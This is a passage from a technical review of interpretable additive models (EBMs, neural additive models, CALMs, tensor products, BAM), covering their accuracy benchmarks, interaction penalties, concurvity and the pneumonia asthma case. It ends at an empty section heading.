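Backfitting relies on changing one curve without moving the others. Di Cecco also tried it with a single network that produced all the curves from shared weights. The error fell for about 15 cycles and then rose sharply, passing 1,000 by the fortieth, because each update disturbed the curves he had already fitted. Training all of this network's curves at once solved the problem and gave an error of 0.376.

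### Boosting one feature at a time

The *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) builds its curves from small decision trees, each of which may use only one feature. The algorithm computes the model's current errors, fits a small tree to them using income alone, and adds a fraction of that tree's output to income's curve. It then recomputes the errors, does the same for debt, and cycles through the features many times. The trees for each feature sum to a step function of that feature, so the model is additive no matter how long training lasts.

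The fraction, called the learning rate, is small so that the order of the features hardly matters. In the bank example, one cycle of backfitting assigns 26 points to income and 6.4 to debt if income is fitted first, but 12.8 to income and 22 to debt if debt is fitted first. With a learning rate of 0.1, one cycle of boosting assigns 2.6 to income and 2.0 to debt in the first case, and 2.5 and 2.2 in the second. Backfitting would eventually reach the same answer from either order, but boosting usually stops early to avoid fitting noise, so later cycles may not correct an imbalance caused by the order.

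Di Cecco's TEAM (Tree Ensemble Additive Model) drops the fixed rotation. Each tree makes a single split on whichever feature reduces the error most, and the model averages several sequences of 1,000 trees trained on resampled data. TEAM had an error of 0.338 on the house prices, the lowest of his exactly additive models. He attributes this partly to the steps these splits produce, which can follow sharp boundaries, such as a coastline, that a smooth network has to round off.

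This result undermines his own conclusion that an error near 0.39, where several of his additive networks ended up, is the best any additive model could do on these data. TEAM is exactly additive and does much better. Changing the fitting method while keeping the model additive closes nearly half the gap between his additive network trained from scratch (0.388) and the unrestricted one (0.282).

### One network per feature

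A *neural additive model* (NAM) gives each feature its own small network and adds up the outputs. Gradient descent trains all the networks together. Each update depends on the error of the total prediction, so the networks learn to divide overlapping effects between them without cycling through the features. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* describes how training can limit overfitting by randomly leaving out whole features and penalizing large outputs. A neural basis model instead trains one shared network to produce a common set of curves and gives each feature its own weighted mixture of them, which needs far fewer parameters than a NAM.

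Another way to build a NAM is to start with one large network and force every weight that connects different features to zero. Di Cecco found that these weights may not stay at zero during training. His optimizer, Adam, keeps a running average of past updates, which moved some of the zeroed weights away from zero again. The measured departure from additivity rose from about 0.000001 to 0.03, while accuracy looked normal. Resetting these weights to zero after every step fixed the problem. Even when a network is described as additive by design, an auditor should still compute some mixed differences on the finished model.

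### Choosing which pairs to add

With 500 features there are 124,750 possible pairs, and a NAM with a network for each pair would have about 850 million parameters. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* reports that, in tests on a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, such models could not run with more than about 100 features.

Lou, Caruana and colleagues dealt with this in 2013 by screening the pairs before fitting any of them. Their algorithm, FAST, takes the errors of the finished additive model. For each pair of features, it splits each feature's range at one point, which divides the cases into four groups, and predicts the average error within each group. It tries many positions for the two splits and ranks the pairs by their largest reduction in squared error. The modeller then fits full pairwise terms for the highest-ranked pairs.

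Table B shows why the screen needs two cuts. With equal numbers of customers in each cell, the best additive score leaves errors of +5 when income and debt are both low or both high, and −5 otherwise. A cut on income alone explains none of the error, because the errors average zero on each side. Cuts on both features separate the four cells and explain all of it.

Screening can miss two kinds of interaction. A pattern that alternates many times, like a fine chessboard, averages out within any four groups. The ranking also adds up improvements over all cases, so an interaction that affects very few people ranks low, even if its effect on them is large. The dangerous drug combination that one patient in 10,000 takes would probably not make the list, so a modeller who has reason to expect such an interaction should add that pair by hand.

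Selection can also happen during training. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* gives each network a set of learned weights over all the features. These weights gradually sharpen until each input of the network takes a single feature. This makes 500 pairwise terms feasible on data with thousands of features, although people are unlikely to read a heat map for every term.

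### How much accuracy additivity costs

Lou and colleagues found in 2013 that models without interactions were significantly less accurate than unrestricted ones, whereas Rudin's examples suggested that interpretable models are often just as accurate. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) supports each view on some datasets. It compares additive and other models on 24 public datasets, training on four fifths of each dataset and testing on the rest, and repeats this five times. Its unrestricted model is XGBoost, a program for boosted trees.

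XGBoost beats a strictly additive EBM on 16 of the 24 datasets, loses on two, and ties on six, where a tie is a difference no larger than the variation between the five test sets. The gaps vary greatly in size. In the table below, RMSE is root mean squared error, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Cases | Measure | Additive EBM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (personal income) | 45,222 | Accuracy | 87.0% | 87.0% |
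| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 10,459 | Accuracy | 72.8% | 71.7% |
| Bank (marketing calls) | 45,211 | Accuracy | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| Phoneme (speech sounds) | 5,404 | Accuracy | 82.7% | 90.0% |
| Churn (lost customers) | 5,000 | Accuracy | 88.7% | 95.9% |
| California house prices | 20,640 | RMSE, $100,000 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Airfoil noise | 1,503 | RMSE, decibels | 4.54 | 1.54 |
| Bike rentals | 17,379 | RMSE, rentals per hour | 100.2 | 39.4 |

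On the churn data, the additive model is seven percentage points less accurate, which means it makes nearly three times as many mistakes. On the airfoil and bicycle data, its typical error is two and a half to three times as large.

The gap seems to be small when the outcome depends heavily on unrecorded factors. Whether someone repays a loan depends on future illness, job loss and luck, which no function of a credit file can predict. The HELOC records come from the FICO competition that Rudin describes, and the additive model's tie on them agrees with her account. The gap is large when the recorded features nearly determine the outcome and interact, as they do for the noise from an aircraft wing, or for bicycle rentals, where the effect of the hour depends on whether people are going to work. The number of cases matters less than one might expect, since the additive model ties on 45,222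 people and loses badly on 1,503 airfoil measurements.

Some large gaps in accuracy may also overstate the value of interactions. On two tasks that predict the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, the additive model's error is more than 2.5 times that of XGBoost. But the 5,875 recordings come from only 42 patients. If one patient's recordings fall into both the training and the test data, a flexible model can use combinations of features such as age and sex to recognize the patient, which would not help it predict severity in new patients.

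The benchmark could also understate the gaps in accuracy, because the models were not tuned for each dataset and XGBoost is the only unrestricted one. The paper mentions TabPFN, a pretrained network for tables, as a possible alternative to XGBoost but does not test it.

Liu and Hiabu tuned their models, trying 200 configurations of each on 27 regression datasets, but their EBM included pairwise terms. In the ten results they highlight, the EBM had a lower error than unrestricted XGBoost on four datasets. On one of the others, an auction verification dataset, its error was nearly five times as large as XGBoost's (1,738 against 369). Each result comes from a single split of the data, so small differences could easily reverse on a different split.

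*Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* gives some idea of how additive models perform with hundreds or thousands of features. It compares its own feature-selecting networks with established methods, none newer than 2022, on six classification tasks. A NAM with one network per feature was within one percentage point of XGBoost on three tasks and one point ahead on another. It was 3.5 points behind on small images of clothing, where a single pixel means little without its neighbours, and almost 5 points behind on a dataset called guillermo.

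These additive models had between 561 and 5,000 curves each, too many for a person to read. Restricting the NAM to 50 learned curves reduced accuracy by 0.9 to 5.1 points. On five of the six tasks, this was a larger loss than the one caused by additivity. Limiting a model to a readable number of terms may therefore reduce accuracy more than making it additive does.

### Penalizing interactions gradually

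Di Cecco measured how much accuracy a network loses when training discourages interactions without forbidding them. He added a penalty proportional to the average squared four-point residual to the training error. On California Housing, he tried nine penalty weights with a small network with one hidden layer, and repeated each run three times. The last column below is the square root of the average squared residual, converted to dollars.

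| Penalty weight | Test error | Average squared residual | Typical residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.370 | 0.855 | $92,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.378 | 0.073 | $27,000 |
| 1 | 0.399 | 0.012 | $11,000 |
| 10 | 0.423 | 0.001 | $3,000 |
| 300 | 0.470 | 0.0001 | $1,000 |

The weakest penalty removed 91 per cent of the measured interaction and raised the error by only 2 per cent. Di Cecco reasonably concludes that most of the interactions the network had learned were redundant. However, the 91 per cent is measured in squared dollars. In dollars, the typical residual fell by 71 per cent to $27,000, which is still too large for anyone who wants to treat the curves as the whole model.

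The penalty also looks less harmful than it is because the smaller network was not making good use of interactions even without it. A larger network, with two hidden layers, had an error of 0.282 without any penalty. A penalty weight of 1 raised its error by 16 per cent, to 0.328, compared with 8 per cent for the smaller network. This made the larger network only slightly more accurate than the exactly additive TEAM, which had an error of 0.338. The strongest penalty in the table gave an error of 0.470, far worse than that of any of the four additive models, so a very strong penalty is a poor way to obtain an additive model.

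Penalizing interactions improved predictions on some small datasets. With 1,599 red wines, the error fell from 0.480 to 0.454 at a penalty weight of 3, and weights between 0.3 and 3 reduced it in all ten repetitions. The unpenalized network had apparently been learning interactions from noise. With 1,030 concrete samples, only a weight of 0.3 helped, and the improvement was smaller than the variation between runs.

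Exactly additive models also did well on small data. On three of six datasets, Di Cecco's best additive model beat his unrestricted network, although the difference on one of them, abalone age, was well within the noise. On the concrete dataset, TEAM's error was 32.3, about half the unrestricted network's 64.2. But a NAM trained from scratch did worse than the network, with an error of 80.1, so TEAM's advantage probably comes more from its trees than from additivity. Testing this would require boosted trees that can use interactions, which Di Cecco did not include.

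He also tested the methods on three medical datasets with 303 to 768 patients, and writes that every additive method beat the unrestricted network on all of them. But in his table, TEAM did slightly worse than the network at predicting the progression of diabetes (0.332 against 0.320). The other results favour the additive methods. For heart disease, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, was 0.895 for the unrestricted network and 0.905 to 0.926 for the additive methods.

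These results come from small networks on small tables, and the full range of penalty weights was tried on only one dataset. The penalty also roughly tripled the training time. Di Cecco sensibly advises against choosing the penalty weight by accuracy alone. When he let an automatic search do this on the house-price data, it chose a weight of about 0.06. The resulting model had an error of 0.301 but lost most of the additivity that the penalty was meant to produce. It makes more sense to decide first how large a residual the users can tolerate.

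For screening pairs, a ranking of interactions in an unrestricted model is a weak guide to which ones an almost additive model will keep. Di Cecco tracked each feature's interactions during training and compared their size before the penalty took effect with their size at the end. Over 20 runs on four datasets, the average rank correlation between the two was only 0.25. In one run on the house prices, the penalty shrank the interactions of latitude and longitude, initially the largest, more than a thousandfold, but those of household occupancy, initially the smallest, only sixfold.

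### What pairwise terms cost the reader

If strict additivity loses too much accuracy, the modeller can relax it while trying to keep the model readable. The most common way is to add pairwise terms. *Interpretability-by-Design* introduces an alternative, the *conditionally additive local model* (CALM), which gives a feature several curves and uses simple conditions to choose between them. The table below shows how much of the accuracy gap between the additive EBM and XGBoost each approach closes, and how many extra plots or curves it needs.

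| Dataset | Gap closed by pairs | Heat maps | Gap closed by CALM | Extra curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 75% | 10 | 62% | 5.4 |
| California house prices | about 80% | 8 | about 30% | 4.2 |
| Airfoil noise | 83% | 5 | 50% | 4.4 |
| Parkinson's, motor score | 58% | 18 | 75% | 15.4 |
| Phoneme | 59% | 5 | 30% | 7.8 |
| Churn | 100% | 18 | 99% | 11.8 |

The researchers set the number of heat maps in advance at about nine for every ten features, so fewer might have been enough. The curve counts are averages over the five training runs.

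Pairwise terms show in full how two features act together, including smooth interactions that no simple condition describes, but no single plot shows what a feature does. In the bicycle model, the hour appears in one curve and seven heat maps. To find how predicted rentals change between 8 and 10 in the morning on a working day, the reader has to add up differences from all eight plots. The change depends on the temperature, the season and other features, and for most working days it lies between −430 and −257. To confirm that the prediction always rises with a feature, the reader has to check every row of every heat map that includes it, together with the curve.

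### Curves that apply under conditions

A CALM's formula resembles an additive model's, but a feature can have several curves, and the other features determine which one applies. In the bicycle model, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 in the morning, it contributes +246 rentals on a working day and −122 on a day off. Moving from 8 to 10 lowers the prediction by 353 on any working day and raises it by 134 on any day off.

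Training has four steps:

1. Fit XGBoost to the data.
2. For each of the features whose effects vary most from case to case in that model, look for conditions on other features that divide the cases into regions where the effect is more uniform.
3. Keep only the divisions that help an additive approximation reproduce XGBoost's predictions.
4. Discard XGBoost and fit the curves to the original data by round-robin boosting, updating each curve only with cases from its own region.

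By default a feature can have at most four curves, selected by at most two successive conditions. The conditions can involve two other features, so a CALM can express some three-way interactions that pairwise terms cannot. On artificial data where the signs of two features determined the curve of a third, the CALM explained 99 per cent of the variance and the model with pairwise terms explained 71 per cent. On a smooth interaction between two features, the CALM did slightly worse, at 96 per cent against 97, because it had to approximate the interaction with a few separate curves.

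On the 24 real datasets, the CALM was clearly more accurate than the additive EBM on 11 and clearly less accurate on none. Compared with the EBM with pairwise terms, it was clearly worse on 11 and better on one. The CALM can also miss interactions entirely. On data from a power plant, it made no divisions, although pairwise terms closed almost half of the gap to XGBoost.

*Interpretability-by-Design* argues that CALMs preserve a property that pairwise terms destroy, namely that each prediction divides into one contribution per feature. The division is less natural than it looks. A CALM can write Table B in two ways, each starting from 10 points:

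| | High income adds | High debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income has two curves | 20 if debt is low, 40 if debt is high | 10 |
| Debt has two curves | 20 | 10 if income is low, 30 if income is high |

The two versions make identical predictions, but for a customer with high income and high debt, income contributes 40 points and debt 10 in the first version, and 20 and 30 in the second. The model reports a single contribution for each feature only because the training algorithm assigned the extra curve, and with it the 20 shared points, to one of them. The bank faces the same choice when it explains a refusal, but with a CALM the choice is made during training and isn't shown.

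The same table also shows that a feature's own curve can miss part of its effect. In the first version, debt has a single curve, on which high debt adds 10 points. But for a customer with high income, raising debt also switches income to its other curve and adds 20 more. CALM plots mark the points where this happens with a dotted line and an arrow for the direction of the hidden jump. In the bicycle model, moving the hour from 6 to 7 switches the curves for temperature and year, which adds between 36 and 334 rentals to the change shown on the hour's own curve. The difference between two points on a curve therefore gives the full change in the prediction only if no dotted line lies between them.

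The conditions are fairly stable. Across the 24 datasets, 71 per cent of the features received the same conditioning features, or none, in all five training runs. More conditions improve accuracy but soon make the plots unreadable. On the bicycle data, using six successive conditions closed 85 per cent of the accuracy gap to XGBoost, compared with 62 per cent before, but a feature can then have up to 64 curves.

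### Sums of products

Liu and Hiabu abandon the additive form and build their model, *Tensor Separation Learning* (TSL), from products such as Table B. TSL sums several stages, each of which is one product minus another. Every factor in a product depends on one feature and is always positive, so increasing a factor increases its own product.

To fit a stage, the algorithm starts with constant factors. It repeatedly picks a feature, splits part of its range in two, and rescales the factors on each side by the multipliers that reduce the squared error most. It averages several versions of the stage fitted to resampled data. The algorithm then fits the next stage to the remaining errors and re-estimates the weights of all the products together.

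A model that is a single positive product is much easier to read. Each factor has one curve, which shows how much it multiplies the prediction (by 1.5, for example), and the model can include interactions among any number of features without a heat map. The model is also additive on the logarithmic scale, which may explain TSL's most striking result. On socmob, a dataset about social mobility, its error was 9.5, against 17.7 to 21.7 for boosted trees, random forests and the EBM. Liu and Hiabu point out that these data are known to be additive on that scale. A GAM with a logarithmic link could also represent that structure, so the result is stronger evidence that the choice of scale matters than that additive models are limited.

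Other data need more products, and the number of curves grows quickly. With ten features, a model limited to two stages can have 40 curves, and one limited to ten stages can have 200. On California house prices, the version with at most two stages had an error of about $54,600 and the version with at most ten had $49,400, while the EBM with pairwise terms had $48,900. Among the models that Liu and Hiabu class as interpretable, TSL was the best on five of the 27 datasets, the EBM on five, and an older method that also adds up products on 13.

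The products in a larger TSL model also can't be interpreted one at a time. In the two-stage model of California, the first stage learned high factors for the longitudes of Los Angeles and San Francisco and for the latitude of the Bay Area. Multiplying the factors gives high prices wherever a longitude and a latitude with high factors cross, including parts of the inland desert. The second stage subtracts the excess, so someone who read only the first stage would wrongly conclude that the model predicts high prices there.

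Like the terms of an additive model, the factors are not unique when features overlap completely. If every customer is either low on both income and debt or high on both, doubling the factor for high income and halving the factor for high debt changes both curves but no customer's prediction. Requiring positive factors prevents the signs from flipping between fits, but Liu and Hiabu acknowledge that it does not make the factors unique, and they advise treating the curves as one of many possible representations.

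## Reading, checking and editing one term

A shape function gives the change in a model's score when one feature moves from one value to another and the others stay the same. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) describes the plots of such functions as an exact account of how the model computes its output, which is correct on the scale where the terms add. But a plot of risk against age shows only how the model's score changes, though readers usually want to know what happens to patients.

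### What one curve shows

Caruana and colleagues' model of pneumonia deaths adds its terms in log-odds. Its curve for age is flat at about −0.27 for patients under 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. Going from 50 to 86 adds 0.62 to the score, which multiplies the odds of death by about 1.9. If a patient's predicted risk is 10 per cent before the age term is added, the same change in age raises the full prediction from 7.8 to 13.6 per cent. As with Alice and Bob, the size of the rise depends on the starting risk.

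Age also appears in at least two of this model's ten pairwise terms, one with respiration rate and one with cancer. Among patients with cancer, the age-cancer term is highest for the youngest, so the age curve alone is a poor guide to their risk.

Holding all other features fixed can also describe an impossible patient. A second model by Caruana and colleagues predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Its 3,956 features include the number of inpatient stays in the last three months, six months and twelve months, and in total. A new admission raises all four counts. If only the three-month count rises, the patient has had the same number of stays, but more recently. For one patient with 40 stays, the four curves contributed 0.21, 0.28, 0.30 and 0.31. Together they add 1.11 to the log-odds, which triples the odds of readmission. This combined effect is much more meaningful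 to a doctor than the four separate contributions.

### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, several institutions tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit. Doctors would admit patients with a high predicted risk of death and treat the others as outpatients. Outpatient care is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one dataset they had an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

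The project also tried an algorithm that learns if-then rules. One of the rules it learned was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But if hospitals sent these patients home because the model predicted a low risk, they would lose the treatment that had kept their risk low. Lipton therefore treats the case as a failure of transfer, since the model's predictions fit the patients in the data but would become wrong if hospitals used them to decide who gets care.

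The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not find out what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more intensive care, and a network might then recommend sending them home. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing a single weight.

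In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which describes 14,199 patients by 46 features, from age and blood pressure to X-ray findings. Of these patients, 1,542 (10.86 per cent) died. The researchers trained several models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 |
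| GAM | 0.854 |
| GA2M (GAM with ten pairwise terms) | 0.858 |

The margins are small. Logistic regression used age bands and other intervals that doctors had chosen. Restricting a GA2M to the same intervals lowered its AUC by about 0.01, so most of its lead over logistic regression probably comes from its finer curves. The comparison also leaves out neural networks. According to the paper, the 1990s network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, which would put it roughly level with the GA2M.

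The GA2M's asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues propose either deleting the term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the score. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which had gone unnoticed in the earlier project. They suspect these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, and would remove or edit both terms if further investigation confirmed this.

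Other plots showed oddities in the records. The recorded heart rate is zero for 91 per cent of patients, and none has a rate between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever prepared the data entered normal rates as zero. The curve still has a value at 80 beats per minute, but that value isn't based on any patient's data.

### What the case proves

The rule learner had found the asthma rule about two decades before the additive model recovered it, and the additive model's authors already knew about it. Di Cecco nonetheless credits the additive model with bringing the rule to light and treats the episode as a template for expert checking. Rules are not additive in general, so the rule learner's discovery supports readable models of any kind. The terms for lung disease and chest pain are better evidence for additive models in particular, because nobody had noticed those patterns before, but the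 explanation for them is still only suspected.

Someone also had to know that asthma is dangerous for a pneumonia patient, because a reader without medical training might have taken the negative term for a discovery. The data needed a column for asthma too. Without it, the model could have picked up part of the pattern through wheezing or chronic lung disease, which are also among the 46 features, and a doctor would have had no asthma plot to check.

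An analyst could also have found the asthma effect in the neural network by switching the asthma entry in each patient's record and comparing the two outputs. The advantage of an additive model is that asthma must change the score by the same amount for every patient, so the effect can't differ in some subgroup. In a GA2M this holds only if no pairwise term contains asthma. The paper plots five of the model's ten pairwise terms, and none of those contains asthma, but the other five might.

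Caruana and colleagues do not report how the repaired model performs, and their test set could not have shown whether the repair was right. The test patients had received the same kind of care, so those with asthma also died less often, and a correct repair should make the model look slightly worse on them. Setting the asthma term to zero isn't neutral either, because it gives asthma patients the same score as otherwise similar patients, although their risk without hospital care is much higher. The data contain few asthma patients who went without that care, so the right value for the term has to come from a source other than these data.

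### One signal shared by two features

Suppose an outcome y equals x1, and a second feature, x2, is nearly a copy of x1. The two features each have a standard deviation of about 1 and typically differ by 0.01. Any model whose two slopes add up to 1 then predicts y almost perfectly.

| Slope for x1 | Slope for x2 | Typical error | Prediction if x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
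| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 5 | −4 | 0.04 | 5 |

A reader would conclude that x2 is irrelevant, helpful or strongly harmful, depending on the model. If y also contains unpredictable noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the last model's overall error is 0.5016 instead of 0.5, a difference that a test on 1,000 cases would often fail to detect. The last column shows what happens if the two features stop varying together after training, for instance when one of two sensors fails.

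Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, give a general definition of this condition, concurvity. It is perfect if there are functions g1 to gp and a constant c, not all zero, such that

c + g1(x1) + ... + gp(xp) = 0

for every case in the data. An analyst can add such a sum to a model without changing any prediction for those cases. In the example above, 4·x1 − 4·x2 is nearly zero everywhere, and adding it to the first model produces the last one.

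Correlations between the raw features can miss concurvity. If x1 follows a normal distribution with mean zero and x2 = |x1|, the two features are uncorrelated, but a V-shaped curve for x1 reproduces x2 exactly. When Siems and colleagues trained a NAM on the outcome y = x2, it used both features, and the correlation between their contributions was 0.92.

Their remedy is to add a penalty to the training error:

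λ × the average of |Corr(fi(xi), fj(xj))| over all pairs of features

The weight λ sets how strongly training discourages correlated contributions. In the V-shaped example, the penalty lowered this correlation from 0.92 to −0.03. In another test, where y = x1, 40 networks were trained from different random starting points for each setting. When the two features were identical, unpenalized networks used both, while penalized networks mostly used only one, which was no more likely to be x1 than the other. When the correlation between the features was 0.9 rather than 1, penalized networks used x1, the correct feature, more often.

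On California house prices, the penalty reduced the average correlation from about 0.2 to 0.05 and raised the typical error by about 10 per cent, from 0.58 to 0.64 on the test data. The contributions of population and number of households largely cancelled each other out without the penalty, and both were small with it. The curve for median income, which is mostly uncorrelated with the other features, hardly changed.

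The penalty makes each model easier to read, but it doesn't determine which reading is right. For correlated pairs such as latitude and longitude, the importance of each feature split into two clusters across the 60 penalized networks, apparently because some networks relied on one feature and some on the other. A clean plot from a single network doesn't show that another run might have relied on the other feature.

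The average can also hide a serious case. With ten features there are 45 pairs, so if one pair is perfectly correlated and the rest are uncorrelated, the average is only 0.02. An analyst should also look at the largest correlation and check how well all the other curves together can reproduce each one. The statistics package mgcv reports measures of concurvity, but Siems and colleagues knew of no software for neural GAMs that did.

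Later work has not settled whether additive models learn consistent shape functions. Di Cecco calls the concurvity penalty complementary to his own penalty on interactions, since a network without interactions can still divide a signal arbitrarily among its terms. He also reports that the additive fitting methods that converged agreed on their shape functions. This agreement is encouraging, but his main experiments use the same house-price data on which Siems and colleagues found that contributions varied from run to run. Retraining the model several times can help show whether a curve is reproducible before anyone relies on it.

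### Equally accurate models that disagree

Models retrained with one algorithm can still agree misleadingly, because they share that algorithm's biases. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) fitted GAMs to ten classification datasets with several algorithms. The four main algorithms had average AUCs within about 0.2 percentage points of each other, but their curves sometimes contradicted one another.

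In the clearest example, models predicted reoffending from six features in the records of 6,172 Florida defendants. A GAM made of splines showed a strong effect of race, while a boosted-tree GAM called EBM-BF showed none. Their AUCs, 74.3 and 74.5 per cent, were too close to choose between them. Length of stay raised the predicted risk steeply in the spline model but had no effect in a third model, which penalizes changes in its curves.

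EBM-BF is an EBM that always grows its next tree on the most informative feature, instead of taking the features in turn. If race overlaps with stronger features, their curves absorb its signal and its own curve is almost flat. A flat curve for race therefore doesn't show that the predictions are unrelated to race. Di Cecco's TEAM also chooses features greedily, so the same concern applies, although he expects averaging over resampled data to correct the imbalance.

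Relying on few features can also hurt small groups. On the Adult income data, EBM-BF's error in predicted probabilities was 5 per cent higher than the ordinary EBM's overall, but 19 per cent higher for the 271 people in the racial category "Other". When Chang and colleagues removed race from the EBM, its error rose by only 0.15 per cent overall, but by 5.6 per cent for 311 people in the American Indian and Eskimo category. They found similar effects in the Florida data, but the groups had only 31 and 11 people, so those results deserve little weight.

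Algorithms also differ in how they treat sudden jumps. In data on deaths in intensive care, the EBM's curve for PFratio, a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen to the blood, drops sharply at 332. Doctors often do not measure the ratio in healthier patients, and their missing values had been filled in with the average, 332. The drop is a real feature of the data and can alert readers to the filled-in values. The spline model could not represent the drop and distorted the curve between 300 and 600.

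The EBM's curve for systolic blood pressure also dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think doctors start more aggressive treatment at these thresholds, so patients just above them do better. Their own simulation weakens this explanation. When they generated artificial outcomes from a smooth blood pressure curve, the tree-based models still produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. So trees can create such steps in the same places even when none exist. The paper still recommends tree-based GAMs, largely because they detect real anomalies. That is reasonable for exploring data, but a jump in a tree-based curve needs confirmation from another source.

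### The set of good models

One can describe the whole Rashomon set of additive models, meaning all those that fit nearly as well as the best one, instead of comparing a handful of algorithms. In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, Zhong, Chen, Rudin and colleagues (2023) represent each curve as a series of steps. Near the best model, the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) rises roughly quadratically as the step heights change. The models whose loss stays below a chosen limit therefore fill a region close to an ellipsoid, which is long in directions where changing the model reduces accuracy only slightly.

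The example of x1 and its near-copy, x2, shows why these directions matter. In the version with noise, if we accept any model whose mean squared error is at most 1 per cent above the minimum, the sum of the two slopes must stay within 0.05 of 1. But the slope for x2 can lie anywhere from about −5 to +5, as long as the slope for x1 compensates. The data therefore barely constrain how the combined effect is divided between the two variables.

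Zhong and colleagues sampled 10,000 good models of deaths in intensive care and examined a dip in the PFratio curve at about 330. The dip appeared in 7,012 of the models, while in some of the others the curve jumped up at the same place. This step covers only 0.012 per cent of the patients, so its height hardly affects the overall loss. That is about three people if the dataset has the 24,508 patients that Chang and colleagues list. Such a small number is hard to reconcile with the explanation that the dip comes from filled-in averages, which should put many patients at the same value. The two research groups may have divided the PFratio values differently.

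Some conclusions hold for the whole set of good models. In a model of diabetes, Zhong and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest importance each feature could have in any good model. Glucose was more important than every other feature even in the model that relied on it least. This range is more informative than the importance of glucose in one model, but it covers only additive models built from the same features.

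### Features that the model lacks

In Lipton's flu example, the weight on vaccination can change sign when the modeller adds age, as invented figures for 2,000 people illustrate. In these figures, vaccination halves everybody's risk of flu.

| Group | Vaccinated people | Their flu risk | Unvaccinated people | Their flu risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 800 | 10% | 200 | 20% |
| Young | 200 | 2% | 800 | 4% |
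| Everyone | 1,000 | 8.4% | 1,000 | 7.2% |

On the logarithmic scale, a model with terms for age and vaccination fits these risks exactly, and its vaccination term is −0.69. A model without age has a vaccination term of +0.15, because most vaccinated people are old. Both models are additive and correctly fitted. The best estimate of a vaccinated person's risk is 8.4 per cent if we know nothing else about them. But someone who used the positive term to decide whether to get vaccinated would avoid a vaccine that works.

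More data from the same source would not help, since the term would still be +0.15 with two million people. The checks for concurvity and disagreement would not help either, because they compare models with the same features. The reader has to ask what else differs between vaccinated and unvaccinated people. The asthma term arose in a similar way, with intensive care as the missing feature. Adding intensive care to the model would be no use for admissions, since doctors must decide whether to admit a patient before they know what care the patient will receive.

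Caruana and colleagues warn against reading their own curves causally, because the curves of correlated features would change if they added or removed features and retrained the model.

### Rough curves

*BAM* argues that the curves in GAMs with pairwise terms can be too irregular for an expert to check, particularly in EBMs and NODE-GAM, a neural GAM built from decision trees. Their contours are jagged and fluctuate over short distances, so a practitioner cannot compare them with existing knowledge in the field. In the paper's proposed model, each term is instead one smooth hill or valley over two features, described by eight numbers: its height, the two coordinates of its centre, its rotation, and its width in four directions. Training also chooses which two features each term uses.

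The model of survival on the *Titanic* is easy to describe when it has three such terms. It adds to the score of first-class women, subtracts from that of third-class adults, and adds a little for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. The accuracy comparison used 15 terms. The table shows five of the six datasets.

| Dataset | Measure | Additive EBM | BAM, 15 terms | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
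| California house prices | Typical error | 0.550 | 0.589 | 0.462 |
| Bike rentals | Typical error | 99.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| *Titanic* survival | AUC | 0.857 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| Adult (personal income) | AUC | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.929 |
| Diabetes | AUC | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.831 |

Simple shapes reduced accuracy somewhat on house prices and income, and very little on diabetes. On bike rentals, where interactions matter strongly, a model with 15 hills and valleys was far more accurate than a strictly additive model with unrestricted curves. The difference on the *Titanic* data was well within the variation between test sets. These results support the claim that much of the roughness in an EBM is unnecessary for prediction.

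The paper reports no user study, so it doesn't show that people understand the model better. To find the effect of being female, a reader has to combine every term that contains sex, and overlapping hills and valleys can cancel each other out, as curves can. The paper leaves concurvity to future work. A hill also slopes down on every side of its peak, and few medical risks have that shape. The paper leaves monotonic shapes to future work too.

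Smoothing can also remove evidence. A curve with a single hill could not have shown the drop at the filled-in PFratio value of 332. Caruana and colleagues similarly report that splines captured the main trends in the pneumonia data but missed detail that their tree-based model found. Their age curve has small jumps at 67 and 86. They suggest that the first might be explained by retirement, with its changes in activity and insurance. The second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, though they allow that it may be an artefact. They attribute a drop above 100 to overfitting.

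Training the model on 100 resampled versions of the data gives error bars, drawn one standard deviation high, that help separate signal from noise. The bars are fairly narrow around 67 and wider from 86 upwards. Plotting the number of patients at each age also helps, because very few were over 95. These checks measure how stable a jump is under resampling, but they can't identify its cause. A jump created by replacing missing values with the average would pass them easily.

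### Deleting, flattening and redrawing a term

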